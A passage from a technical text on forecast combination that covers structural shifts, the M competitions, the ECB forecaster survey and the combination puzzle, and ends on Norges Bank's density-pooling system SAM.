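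Stock and Watson also tried adding the term spread to every output model. The combined forecasts still usually beat the benchmark, but by less and not as reliably. When the term spread stopped predicting output well in the US, all the models became less accurate at once, so their errors no longer cancelled. This seems to be good evidence that the original average worked partly because its models failed at different times.

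Stock and Watson thought the standard theory of combining could not easily explain why averaging such unstable forecasts works, because the theory assumes stability. Hendry and Clements had already proposed that instability is the reason averaging works.

### What an abrupt shift does to the average

Suppose that growth depends on exports and credit, two unrelated variables, each with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. Growth equals their sum plus a random part with a variance of 0.16. One forecaster's model includes only exports, and the other's only credit. Each model omits the whole effect of the other variable, so each has a mean squared error of 1 + 0.16 = 1.16. The average of the two forecasts omits half the effect of each variable. Halving an error cuts its variance to a quarter, so the average has a mean squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.66.

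If credit jumps by 1, the credit model's error doesn't change, because the model includes the jump. The exports model's forecast is 1 too low on average, which adds 1 to its mean squared error. The average forecast is only 0.5 too low, which adds 0.25. The table shows the mean squared errors for this jump and two larger ones.

| | Exports model | Credit model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.66 |
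| Credit jumps by 1 | 2.16 | 1.16 | 0.91 |
| Credit jumps by 2 | 5.16 | 1.16 | 1.66 |
| Exports jump by 2 | 1.16 | 5.16 | 1.66 |

Hendry and Clements simulated the two credit jumps with models estimated from only 20 observations. The errors were a little higher because the coefficients were less exact, but the ranking for each jump was the same. For the smaller jump, the error was 2.24 for the model that missed it, 1.28 for the one that included it and 0.95 for the average. For the larger jump, the errors were 5.25, 1.47 and 1.76.

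In this example, the unaffected model beats the average when the jump is larger than about 1.4. But to benefit from this, a forecaster has to know which variable will jump. Suppose credit jumps by 2 and some years later exports jump by the same amount. A forecaster who picks the credit model because it won the first time will have a mean squared error of 5.16 the second time, while the average has 1.66 both times. Fitted weights would lead to a milder version of the same mistake, because they would favour the credit model after its success.

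The average does less well when a shift makes both models err in the same direction. In one simulation, the two variables usually moved in opposite directions, and one of them jumped. Both models then forecast too low, with mean squared errors of 1.23 and 3.48. The average had an error of 2.07, so it gave some protection against picking the worse model but was clearly less accurate than the better one.

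The account is hardest to apply when something changes that none of the models include. Hendry and Clements simulated this too, by shifting a third variable that was missing from both models. The forecasts were all about 2 too low, and the mean squared errors were 6.28 and 5.56 for the models and 5.00 for their average. Almost 4 of the average's 5.00 came from the shared bias, which averaging did not reduce. Averaging did reduce the remaining scatter by more than a third compared with the better model, from about 1.6 to 1.0, but this lowered the mean squared error by only 10%. A combined forecast can therefore beat the individual models and still be badly wrong, as can happen in an episode like the inflation surge of 2021–23.

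The argument shows that shifts can make an average more accurate than all its members over several episodes, but not that shifts caused the gains in the seven countries. Still, it fits two of Stock and Watson's findings that the standard theory doesn't explain well: past success is a poor guide to later success, and pooling works less well when all the models depend on the same unstable predictor.

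### The M competitions

Seven countries over forty years give only a limited number of independent tests. Since 1982, the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised much larger tests, the M competitions, in which entrants forecast many series without seeing the outcomes. The fourth, M4, took place in 2018 and used 100,000 series, mostly from business, economics, finance and demography.

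Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) give the results in *The M4 Competition*. The overall score averages two measures of absolute error, each divided by that of a naive forecast, which repeats the last value adjusted for the season. A score of 1 matches the naive forecast, and lower is better.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Winner: exponential smoothing joined to a neural network | 0.821 |
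| Runner-up: combination with learned weights | 0.838 |
| Median of four statistical methods | 0.848 |
| Theta, a single statistical method | 0.897 |
| Simple average of three exponential-smoothing methods | 0.898 |
| Automatic selection of an ARIMA model | 0.903 |
| Automatic selection of an exponential-smoothing model | 0.908 |

The simple average beat the best of its three component methods, even though the other two were much worse (the three scored 0.907, 0.971 and 0.975 on their own). It also beat the two selection procedures, which choose a model for each series by how well it fits, with a penalty for complexity. But the margins were only about 1%, and Theta did as well as the average without any combining.

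Combining better methods made a larger difference. The median of four methods, which needs no estimated weights, scored 0.848, and the runner-up's learned weights improved on this by only about 1%. The runner-up's designers trained a machine-learning algorithm to set the weights from features such as the strength of a series' trend and seasonal pattern. They had many thousands of series to train on, whereas a forecaster of one country's GDP has only one short record.

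The winner, Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, trained a neural network across many series and used exponential smoothing to follow the level and seasonal pattern of each. Smyl also averaged the forecasts of several networks, so the winning entry used pooling even though it could be counted as a single model.

In 2020, entrants in the next competition, M5, forecast Walmart's sales. The winner took an equally weighted average of several models built with one machine-learning technique, decision trees, and had an error about 22% lower than the best benchmark. The models differed mainly in which parts of the sales data they learned from. This suggests that averaging can be worthwhile even when the models don't have completely different designs, though most of the improvement over the benchmark probably came from using decision trees.

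### Pretrained time-series models

Combinations of older methods have more trouble matching a newer kind of single model, a large neural network trained on a great many series. Once trained, it can forecast a new series without further training. Shchur and colleagues (2025) compared several of these models on 100 forecasting tasks in *fev-bench*, and the leading ones were well ahead of a combination of classical statistical methods. Amazon's model, introduced by Ansari and colleagues (2025) in *Chronos-2*, came first on the same tasks, so it was a better choice there than the older combination.

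Garza and Rosillo (2025), in *TimeCopilot*, combined several pretrained models and reported the best probability forecasts at the time on GIFT-Eval, another large benchmark. Combining strong models usually brings a much smaller gain than replacing weak ones, and it takes more computation because every model has to be run. These rankings call for some caution, because the models' training data may include some of the test series or close relatives of them.

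### When picking is the better choice

Picking one model makes sense when it is much more accurate than the others and there is good reason to expect this to last. A long record is weaker evidence than it seems. The term spread's success came from fourteen years in one country. Four-quarter forecasts made in successive quarters overlap, so there were only about fourteen separate years of growth to judge it by. The M4 winner did well across 100,000 series of many kinds, which is much better evidence for using a method on a new series, although that series could still shift.

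The best method can also depend on the variable being forecast. Leroux, Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2017), in *Forecasting economic activity in data-rich environment*, compared five classes of models and found that combinations and models with many predictors were best for real economic activity. For changes in inflation, they singled out an ARMA(1,1), a very small model that uses only the latest value and the latest forecast error.

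A pool can also lose because it contains very poor members. Suppose ten unbiased forecasts have unrelated errors, each with a variance of 1. Their average has an error variance of 0.10. If someone adds an eleventh forecast with a variance of 9, the variance of the average rises to (10 + 9)/121, or 0.157. More generally, adding an unrelated forecast to a simple average of $n$ equally accurate ones helps only if

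$$\text{new error variance} < \left(2 + \frac{1}{n}\right) \times \text{error variance of each existing forecast}$$

This gives the earlier limit of three times the variance for a pool of one. The limit falls to about twice the variance for a large pool, so new members must meet a stricter standard as the pool grows.

Hendry and Clements suggest trimmed means or medians so that one very bad forecast can't do much damage. This works if the bad forecasts are few and extreme, but a median doesn't help when most of the forecasts are poor. The forecaster then has to remove whole groups of models. Stock and Watson give an example for US consumer prices eight quarters ahead. A pool of all the models had relative errors of 0.81 in the first period and 0.78 in the second, compared with 0.72 and 0.69 for a smaller pool that used only measures of economic activity such as unemployment. The smaller pool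 was better in both periods, and economists had long expected activity to affect inflation, so there was a reasonable case for leaving out the other models.

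## Simple averages compared with fitted weights: the ECB's survey of forecasters

The European Central Bank (ECB) has surveyed professional forecasters every quarter since 1999. They forecast inflation, real GDP growth and the unemployment rate, mostly using models and then adjusting the results by judgement. The ECB publishes a simple average of their answers. It now has more than 25 years of records of who forecast well, so it could try to give the better forecasters more weight.

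Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues report in *A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF* that about 60 to 65% of respondents work for financial institutions, up from about half in the early years. New members should have experience forecasting the euro-area economy and should produce their forecasts independently. Respondents forecast the current calendar year, the next two and one later year, as well as the points one and two years after the latest data. In the first round of 2026, they forecast average GDP growth of 1.2% and inflation of 1.8% for that year (Investment Executive, 2026).

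The average has been about as accurate as the projections by central bank staff. Its root mean squared error for inflation was 0.99 times theirs one year ahead and 1.08 times two years ahead. But its one-year-ahead forecasts for 2020 to 2023, a period that included the inflation surge, were 3.04 percentage points too low on average, while those for 2009 to 2019 were 0.16 points too high.

On average, 58 forecasters reply in each round, out of about 75 who have replied at least once in the previous two years. By early 2024 nobody had answered every round, and only 16 had answered more than 90% of them. Some left because their employers merged or joined a forecasting network. Without newcomers, the number of replies would have fallen to about 40. Changes in who replies can affect the published average even if nobody revises their forecast. If three people forecast 1%, 2% and 3% and the third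 drops out, the average falls from 2% to 1.5%.

Fitting weights is harder with such a panel because new forecasters have no track record and most others have gaps in theirs, while a simple average needs only the latest forecasts.

### Whether anything beats the published average

*Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) compares the ECB survey's simple average with trimmed means, weights based on past performance and weights estimated by least squares. It also tests Bayesian shrinkage, which lets the data move the weights only part of the way from a starting assumption, and principal components, which summarise the panel by a few patterns of shared movement. Few of these methods beat the simple average for GDP growth or unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation.

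However, someone who tries many methods will probably find one that looks good by luck. With twenty useless methods, each with an independent 5% chance of looking significantly better than the average, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Genre and colleagues therefore used White's reality check, which estimates how far the best method would beat the average by chance if none were really better. After this correction, they warned against assuming that any of the improvements would last. An earlier version, *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters* (2010), still found a significant improvement for inflation after correcting for the number of methods, so even this result was fragile.

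Lee and Lee (2025), in *How to Summarize the Survey of Professional Forecasters?*, ran a newer test with data up to the second quarter of 2025. They forecast four quarters ahead, using weights estimated from the previous 41 or 63 quarters. Three of their methods start from the simple average and adjust it according to how far each forecaster's prediction is from it. Ridge regression penalises large adjustments, boosting makes many tiny successive adjustments, and the adaptive lasso ignores most forecasters and adjusts for the rest. The fourth method is ordinary regression with no penalty. The table shows each method's mean squared error divided by that of the simple average.

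| Variable and test period | Ordinary regression | Adaptive lasso | Boosting | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 2010–19 | 8.58 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| GDP growth, 2010–19 | 12.80 | 1.89 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| Unemployment, 2010–19 | 12.05 | 1.29 | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| Inflation, 2015–25 | 17.68 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GDP growth, 2015–25 | 834.66 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Unemployment, 2015–25 | 28.34 | 0.82 | 1.23 | 1.22 |

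No method beat the simple average for GDP growth. Ordinary regression performed badly in every case because it had to estimate dozens of weights from a few dozen quarters. All three penalised methods reduced the error for inflation in the later period, by 9 to 23%, but this result may depend heavily on a few quarters. The survey average's mean squared error for inflation one year ahead was about thirty times higher in 2020–23 than in 2009–19, so the inflation surge counts for much more than the quiet years in any comparison that includes both.

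Other research also suggests that inflation is the more promising case. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) cites several studies in which Bayesian model averaging forecast inflation better than simple averages did. This method gives more weight to models that the data make more probable.

Language models can also combine the forecasts. In *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025), an ensemble of language models was significantly more accurate than the ECB survey's simple average one year ahead, but the improvement two years ahead was smaller and not significant. Tests on past data need care because a language model may have learned the outcomes during training.

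### What it costs to estimate the weights

These results are examples of the combination puzzle, the repeated finding that a simple average does at least as well as weights that should be optimal in theory. Weights that minimize the expected squared error can't do worse than equal weights if the forecaster knows them exactly. The puzzle is why estimated weights so often do worse.

With two unbiased forecasts, the variance of the combined error is a quadratic function of the weight $w$ on the first, with its minimum at the optimal weight $w^*$. One can therefore write it as

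$$V(w) = V(w^*) + (w-w^*)^2 D$$

where $D$ is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts' errors. Setting $w$ to one half shows that equal weights cost $(w^*-\tfrac12)^2 D$.

Suppose the errors have standard deviations of 2 and 2.2 and a correlation of 0.8. Then $D$ is 1.80 and the optimal weight on the better forecast is 0.73. But using equal weights instead raises the error variance only from 3.87 to 3.97, or 2.5%.

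Now suppose the forecaster estimates the weight from $T$ past periods. The estimate $\hat w$ is right on average, but sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and its mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the next forecasts. The expected cost is the average of $(\hat w-w^*)^2D$, which is the sampling variance of the weight times $D$. Estimating the weight is therefore better than using one half only if

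$$\operatorname{var}(\hat w) < (w^*-\tfrac12)^2$$

The typical error in the weight has to be smaller than the distance between the optimal weight and one half. In the example, this distance is 0.23.

The size of the typical mistake follows from treating the weight as a regression coefficient. The standard formula for its variance gives

$$\operatorname{var}(\hat w) \approx \frac{V(w^*)}{T\,D}$$

Multiplying by $D$ shows that estimating the weights raises the expected squared error by about $V(w^*)/T$. In the example this increase is 3.87/T, which falls to 0.10 after about forty periods. A forecaster with ten years of quarterly data would therefore do about equally well with fitted and equal weights, even though the optimal weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

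Each additional weight increases the error variance by about the same amount. With $n$ forecasts there are $n-1$ weights to estimate, because the weights must sum to one, so estimation adds roughly $(n-1)/T$ of the optimal variance. For ten forecasters and 80 quarters, this is 9/80, or about 11%.

This approximation is too low when there are nearly as many forecasters as periods. If the errors are normally distributed, stable and independent from one period to the next, the exact figure is $(n-1)/(T-n)$. The table compares the two. Its last row uses 35 forecasters because about that many answered every round of the ECB survey from the second quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2024.

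| Forecasters | 40 quarters, rough | 40 quarters, exact | 80 quarters, rough | 80 quarters, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 10% | 11% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 23% | 30% | 11% | 13% |
| 35 | 85% | 680% | 43% | 76% |

The cost may be even higher in practice, because one-year-ahead forecasts made every quarter overlap.

### Why the right weights are worth so little

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the optimal weights would not improve the forecast much. If they halved the error variance, an 11% loss from estimation error would hardly matter. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, therefore calculated how large the improvement could be.

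Elliott used the survey of US forecasters now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia to decide which cases were realistic. The forecasters' errors in predicting GDP had similar variances, and only one of 1,229 pairs had a negative correlation. If the variances are equal and none of the correlations or optimal weights are negative, the error variance of a simple average of three forecasts is at most 11% higher than that of the optimal combination. For four forecasts, the limit is 25%.

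Even these limits require an unlikely pattern of errors. The loss from averaging reaches 11% when two of the three forecasters have unrelated errors and the third adds nothing to their average. If the first two have an error correlation of 0.4, the loss from averaging all three is below 5%, and fitted weights would need about 42 periods of data to match the simple average.

Equal weights can also be optimal when the forecasters differ. Elliott shows that this happens whenever each forecaster's error variance and covariances with the others add up to the same total. Suppose the first two of three forecasters each have an error variance of 4 and a covariance of 2 with each other, while the third has a variance of 5 and a covariance of 1 with each of them. All three totals are 7, so the optimal weight on each forecaster is a third. The third forecaster is less accurate, but its errors are less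 correlated with the others' errors, which makes up for the lower accuracy.

Errors that all forecasters share make the weights matter even less. If two forecasters have unrelated errors with variances of 1 and 2, the optimal weights are two thirds and one third. These weights give a combined variance of 0.67, while the simple average gives 0.75, which is 12.5% higher. If an oil-price shock that neither foresaw, with a variance of 4, then adds the same error to both forecasts, the optimal weights don't change. But the variances rise to 4.67 and 4.75, a difference of less than 2%.

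The shock also makes the weights harder to estimate. By the earlier formula, fitted weights would break even after about eight periods without the shock, but only after 56 with it. Elliott (2011) made this argument in general terms in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*. It probably applies to the ECB survey, because Allayioti and colleagues attribute around 80% of its one-year-ahead inflation errors to wrong assumptions about variables such as oil prices and exchange rates.

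### Where the explanations differ

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to estimation error in the weights, based on simulations and a reanalysis of some of Stock and Watson's results. They concluded that the simple average's advantage in those results was too small to matter in practice. They recommended ignoring the correlations between forecast errors when estimating weights, because estimating those correlations adds more noise.

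Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, trace the mistake to an earlier step, the derivation of the optimal weights. The usual formula treats the weights as fixed numbers, although the forecaster will replace them with estimates. They argue that the derivation should account for this estimation from the start, which may change the best weights to aim for. They also point out that estimated weights can bias a combination of unbiased forecasts. If one of two forecasts tends to get a high weight when it is the higher of the two, the combination will be too high on average.

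This theoretical difference mattered little in their simulations, where the bias was negligible. The simulations combined two forecasts using weights estimated from 30 observations. When the forecasts were equally accurate, the fully estimated weights gave a variance about 3 to 4% higher than equal weights, close to the 1/30 from the rough formula. Ignoring the correlation almost eliminated this increase in most cases.

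*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) disagrees more directly. It argues that in large samples, estimating the weights adds almost no variation to measured accuracy compared with estimating the models, so standard tests can't distinguish between different combinations of the same models. Both accounts can be partly right. The variance curve is nearly flat around the best weight, so the accuracy lost by estimating the weights falls in proportion to $1/T$, while the chance variation in a comparison of two methods falls more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. A loss of a few per cent can therefore be real but undetectable. For example, ridge regression's 4% improvement for euro-area inflation in 2010–19 had a p-value of 0.40, so an improvement at least that large would be quite likely by chance.

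All these explanations are easiest to apply when the best weights stay the same. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) also discusses abrupt changes in the economy, which Hendry and Clements had used to explain the success of averaging. If the best weights move, a longer record may not help, because a regression estimates something like their past average. In a special survey of the ECB's forecasters in 2023, three quarters of respondents said the accuracy of their forecasts had changed considerably since 2020, and most had changed their models or long-term forecasts. Their records from 2015 may therefore be a poor guide to how good their present methods are.

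### Shrinking, trimming and the median

Shrinkage is a compromise between equal weights and fully fitted ones. With two forecasts, the shrunken weight is

$$w_\lambda = \tfrac12 + \lambda(\hat w-\tfrac12)$$

where $\lambda=0$ gives equal weights and $\lambda=1$ gives the fitted ones. Under the same assumptions as before, the expected cost is

$$D\left[(1-\lambda)^2(w^*-\tfrac12)^2+\lambda^2\operatorname{var}(\hat w)\right]$$

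The first term is the cost of staying too close to one half, and the second is the cost of trusting a noisy estimate. The best value of $\lambda$ is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{(w^*-\tfrac12)^2}{(w^*-\tfrac12)^2+\operatorname{var}(\hat w)}$$

In the earlier example with forty periods, the two quantities are about equal, so the forecaster should use weights halfway between the equal and fitted ones. This cuts the expected loss from about 0.10 to 0.05, which is lower than with either equal or fitted weights. In practice the forecaster doesn't know $w^*$ and has to guess or estimate $\lambda$, so the benefit will usually be smaller.

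Restricting the weights is another form of shrinkage. *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* (Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone, 2012) found that fitted weights were workable on the ECB survey, even with many forecasters, provided the weights were positive and summed to one. These constraints rule out the large offsetting weights that magnify estimation errors.

Another method, Elliott's, chooses which forecasts to average. It calculates the past error of the simple average for every possible group of two or more forecasts, then uses the average with the smallest error. With four forecasts there are only eleven averages to compare. Elliott tested the method against the simple average of all forecasts and fitted weights on thousands of groups of three US forecasters. Its main advantage was that it was the least accurate of the three methods in only 12% of groups, compared with 29% for the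 simple average and 59% for fitted weights. It was the most accurate in 27% of groups, compared with 45% for the simple average.

Elliott and Liao (2025) updated this work in *Combining Forecasts – On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*. They simulated eight forecasters with 100 periods of past data. In one case, they drew positive error correlations at random and kept only the draws in which no optimal weight was negative. In the other, two forecasters had unrelated errors and the remaining six were almost copies of one another, so the best combination used only the first two. The table shows the mean squared errors.

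| Method | Random correlations | Six near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| Fitted weights | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Shrinkage | 1.41 | 1.70 |
| Average of the best past group | 1.45 | 1.53 |

Shrinkage did as well as the simple average in the first case. It gained little in the second case, where equal weights were a poor starting point and searching for a group did best because it could drop the copies.

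Trimmed means and medians need no past data. If five people forecast inflation of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.6 and 3.1%, the mean is 1.6%, but the median is 1.2% and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts, is 1.3%. A winsorized mean instead replaces those two forecasts with their nearest neighbours, 1.6 and 1.1, which gives 1.32%.

Wang and colleagues found that studies disagree on whether the mean or the median is better, with at least one finding no significant difference. They report more encouraging results for trimmed and winsorized means when forecasts vary widely. However, an extreme forecast may be right. If inflation in the example turned out to be 3%, the median, the trimmed mean and the winsorized mean would all have reduced the influence of the only good forecast.

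### When fitted weights win

Fitted weights are most likely to beat the simple average when there are few forecasts, a long and stable record, and large differences in accuracy. In simulations by Claeskens and colleagues, fitted weights reduced the variance by up to about 15% when one forecast was much better than the other, even with only 30 observations. Large gains are also possible when the best weights are negative. When Elliott and Liao allowed negative weights in a simulation with four forecasters, fitted weights had a mean squared error of 1.52, compared with 1.58 for the simple average. This advantage depends on stable error correlations, which were built into the simulation.

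A forecaster can sometimes correct a fault in the combination separately. Liu and Vasnev found that adjusting for the previous period's error, as they did with the airline forecasts, made many poorly performing optimal-weight combinations competitive.

The evidence for fitted weights is stronger in the US survey than in the ECB's. Lee and Lee applied the same methods to US forecasts one quarter ahead, estimating the weights from 114 to 187 quarters of data. For 2010–19, ridge regression had a mean squared error 14% lower than the simple average for inflation and 21% lower for unemployment. The longer record and shorter horizon probably both helped, although ordinary regression still did worse than the simple average in every test.

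The best method also changed. For US inflation, the adaptive lasso was slightly worse than the simple average in 2010–19 but 36% better in the decade to mid-2025. Ridge regression was 8% better than the simple average in that later decade. A forecaster who chose ridge regression for its record up to 2019 would have beaten the simple average, but by much less than one who chose the adaptive lasso.

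## Norges Bank: pooling whole probability distributions

A survey average is a single number, but a central bank setting interest rates also wants to know how likely growth or inflation is to end up far from it. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, introduced its System for Averaging Models (SAM) in 2008. *Evaluating real-time forecasts from Norges Bank's system for averaging models* (Jore, 2012) reports that the first version averaged point forecasts from the eight models with the best records. Later versions pooled density forecasts from many more models, and in 2010 the bank began to publish the results as fan charts.

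The bank has since replaced SAM with the System for Model Analysis in Real Time (SMART), which has about 1,100 models. SMART averages point forecasts (Bowe, Friis and colleagues, 2023, *A SMARTer way to forecast*), so in this respect the bank has gone back to the simpler method. Both systems forecast mainland GDP, which leaves out petroleum and international shipping, and core inflation, which leaves out energy prices and tax changes.

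### The models in SAM

By 2011, SAM had 221 models of GDP and 171 of inflation. *Short-term forecasting of GDP and inflation in real-time* (Aastveit, Gerdrup and Jore, 2011) divides them into three classes.

Vector autoregressions forecast several variables together, each from recent values of all of them. In a model with growth, inflation and the interest rate, next quarter's growth depends on the latest figures for all three, and so does next quarter's inflation. To look further ahead, the forecaster feeds the first forecasts back into the model as if they were data. SAM had 149 of these models for GDP. Most applied the same idea with different variables, numbers of past quarters or stretches of data.

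Leading-indicator models add a series that tends to move before GDP or is published sooner. If manufacturers report falling orders in May, such a model can use that information before the first GDP figure for that quarter appears in August. SAM had 67 of these models for GDP, and most combined GDP with one indicator.

SAM had only five factor models, which use dozens of series at once. Series such as employment, retail sales and industrial production tend to rise and fall together, so a factor model summarises them as a few common movements and forecasts GDP from those.

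A simple average of all 221 GDP models would have put 67% of the weight on vector autoregressions and 2% on factor models, just because it is easy to make many versions of a vector autoregression. SAM therefore pooled the models within each class first, then pooled the three results.

### How past densities become weights

Each model produced a density forecast for the current quarter and the next three. The bank's economists judged the models by how much probability density their forecasts had given to the outcomes of earlier quarters, with each forecast using only the data available when it was made. For GDP, they took the outcome to be the fifth published figure, which comes a year after the first and should be more accurate.

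The weight of a GDP model was proportional to the product of these past densities. If $f_{i,t}(y_t)$ is the density that model $i$ gave to the outcome in quarter $t$, then

$$w_i = \frac{\prod_t f_{i,t}(y_t)}{\sum_j \prod_t f_{j,t}(y_t)}$$

Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, a model's weight depends on its total log score. These weights can become very unequal. Suppose one of two models gives the outcome 10% more density than the other in every quarter. Its weight is 0.72 after ten quarters and 0.98 after forty, when the combined forecast is almost the same as that model's own.

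For inflation, SAM used the Bates–Granger combination, which weights each model in inverse proportion to its mean squared error. The weights don't become more unequal just because the record is longer. Aastveit and colleagues preferred this rule because there was some evidence that log-score weights made the densities too narrow.

The economists then applied the same rule to the three classes. They calculated separate weights for each forecast horizon and updated them as new outcomes came in.

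### Linear and logarithmic pools

SAM used a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the densities:

$$p(y) = \sum_i w_i f_i(y)$$

If one model puts the chance of a recession at 10% and another at 30%, a linear pool with equal weights puts it at 20%. The main alternative is a logarithmic pool, which multiplies the densities after raising each to the power of its weight:

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{c}\prod_i f_i(y)^{w_i}$$

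The constant $c$ makes the total probability one. A value gets a high density in this pool only if no heavily weighted model assigns it a very low density.

Suppose two models forecast growth with normal densities that both have a standard deviation of 1, but have means of 1% and 4%. With equal weights, both pools have a mean of 2.5%. The variance of the linear pool is the average variance of the models plus the average squared distance of their means from 2.5:

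$$1 + 1.5^2 = 3.25$$

This is a standard deviation of 1.80, so the pool is much wider than either model's distribution. It also has two peaks, one near 1% and one near 4%. Two equally weighted normal densities produce two peaks whenever their means are more than two standard deviations apart. With means of 2% and 3%, the pool would have a single peak and a standard deviation of 1.12.

For the logarithmic pool, the squared terms in the exponents of the two normal densities average to

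$$\tfrac12(y-1)^2 + \tfrac12(y-4)^2 = (y-2.5)^2 + 2.25$$

The 2.25 doesn't depend on $y$, so it becomes part of the constant. The result is a normal density with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and its width isn't affected by the models' disagreement.

The table gives the log scores of the two pools for three possible outcomes. Lower scores are better.

| Actual growth | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
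|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.04 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 1.60 | 2.04 |
| −1% | 3.61 | 7.04 |

The logarithmic pool does better if the truth lies halfway between the models. The linear pool does better if one of the models is right, and much better if growth falls outside the range of both forecasts.

A fan chart shows the pooled density for each future quarter as shaded bands, which usually get wider further into the future. SAM's charts had bands for 30, 50, 70 and 90% probability. In the example, a 90% band that leaves 5% probability on each side would run from −0.3 to 5.3% for the linear pool and from 0.9 to 4.1% for the logarithmic one. But a fan chart can't show two peaks. For the linear pool, the darkest band, which covers the middle 30%, would run from 1.5 to 3.5%, even though growth near 1% or 4% is more likely than growth near 2.5%.

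### Why a linear pool can be too wide

If every model is calibrated, a linear pool of their densities is too wide unless the models agree. The averaging formula for squared errors explains why. For calibrated models, the stated variance equals the mean squared error on average, so

$$\text{mean squared error of the pool's mean} = \text{average variance} - \text{disagreement}$$

$$\text{variance of the linear pool} = \text{average variance} + \text{disagreement}$$

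Disagreement here is the average squared distance of the models' means from the pool's mean. It makes the pooled forecast more accurate, but the linear pool adds it to the forecast's variance, so the stated variance is too large by twice the disagreement.

In the example of the exports and credit models, averaging lowered the mean squared error from 1.16 to 0.66, so the disagreement was 0.50. If both models stated their uncertainty correctly, the linear pool's average variance would be 1.66, two and a half times the correct value of 0.66. The logarithmic pool's variance would be 1.16, which is also too large.

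But models are often overconfident. Suppose each model's builder forgot about the missing variable and stated a variance of only 0.16, which covers just the random part of growth. The linear pool would have an average variance of 0.16 + 0.50 = 0.66, which is exactly right. The logarithmic pool would be far too narrow, with a variance of 0.16. So whether the linear pool's extra width is a fault depends on the models in it. Forecasters can also correct the width afterwards, as meteorologists do with weather ensembles.

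Aastveit and colleagues checked SAM's calibration by recording where in the forecast distribution each outcome fell. With calibrated forecasts, about a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution. For GDP growth from 2000 to 2009, too many fell in the middle. None fell in the top tenth of the forecasts for the current quarter, the next one or the one after, although about four of the 39 should have. The distributions were therefore somewhat too wide.

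They blame data revisions, because the models were fitted to volatile GDP figures but tested against the smoother fifth release. The densities looked much better calibrated against the latest figures, which supports this explanation, although linear pooling would also tend to make them too wide. The inflation densities were reasonably well calibrated.

### Optimal prediction pools

SAM's log-score weights depend on how well each model did alone. In 2007, Stephen Hall and James Mitchell proposed choosing the weights that give the pool itself the best log score over past outcomes, and John Geweke and Gianni Amisano later developed the theory of these optimal prediction pools. The weights are positive or zero, sum to one, and maximise

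$$\sum_t \ln\left(\sum_i w_i f_{i,t}(y_t)\right)$$

The two methods can give very different weights. Suppose model A gives the outcome a density of 0.4 in six calm quarters and 0.1 in four turbulent ones, while model B's densities are the other way round. The product of A's densities is sixteen times the product of B's, so SAM's rule gives A a weight of 16/17. The optimal pool gives A a weight of only 2/3.

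| Method | Weight on A | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 1 | 1.47 |
| SAM's log-score weights | 0.94 | 1.43 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| Optimal pool | 0.67 | 1.37 |

With a hundred quarters in the same proportions, SAM's rule would put practically all the weight on A, but the optimal weight would still be two thirds. SAM's rule makes sense if one of the models is true and the forecaster wants to find it. If all the models are wrong in different ways, the rule loses the protection that pooling gives against turbulent quarters. The optimal pool's advantage over equal weights is small here, and it comes from fitting the weights to the same ten quarters, so it could easily disappear on new data.

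In their own tests, Aastveit and colleagues found that SAM's weights did at least as well as some common alternatives, and that pooling was more accurate than trying to pick the best model in advance.

### Updating the pool during a quarter

The best model for Norwegian GDP depended on both the horizon and the date, which makes it harder to pick one. Statistics Norway publishes GDP about 50 days after a quarter ends, so at the start of a quarter, even a forecast for that quarter is two quarters ahead of the latest figure. Surveys, prices and monthly statistics arrive before the GDP figure, and each changes a different set of forecasts. A new business tendency survey, for example, changed the forecasts from 33 indicator models and one factor model in SAM, while those from the vector autoregressions for GDP changed only three times a quarter.

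Aastveit and colleagues reran all the models after each data release from 2000 to 2009. The factor models were usually the most accurate class for growth in the current and next quarter, but once the business tendency survey was out, the indicator models forecast the current quarter best. Vector autoregressions did relatively better at longer horizons, where the latest news matters less. The pool did well throughout because its weights moved towards whichever class had done best at that horizon and point in the quarter.

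New data made the forecasts for the current and next quarter more accurate, and the GDP release had the largest effect. But forecasts three quarters ahead barely improved. For inflation, little helped except new inflation figures, and the indicator models did best most of the time. The most important one used just two monthly series, core inflation and registered unemployment.

### SAM against the bank's own forecasts

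Norges Bank also publishes official forecasts, which combine models with staff judgement. Jore cites a study by Bjørnland and colleagues, who compared inflation forecasts for 2001–09 and found that an early version of SAM was more accurate than the official forecasts at every horizon. SAM did not exist for most of those years, so the researchers had to reconstruct what it would have forecast.

Jore then compared the forecasts that SAM and the bank had actually made from mid-2008 to late 2011. The table shows their root mean squared errors for four-quarter growth and inflation, in percentage points. A horizon of 1 is the first quarter without a published figure.

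| Horizon | GDP, bank | GDP, SAM | Inflation, bank | Inflation, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 1.11 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 1.71 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
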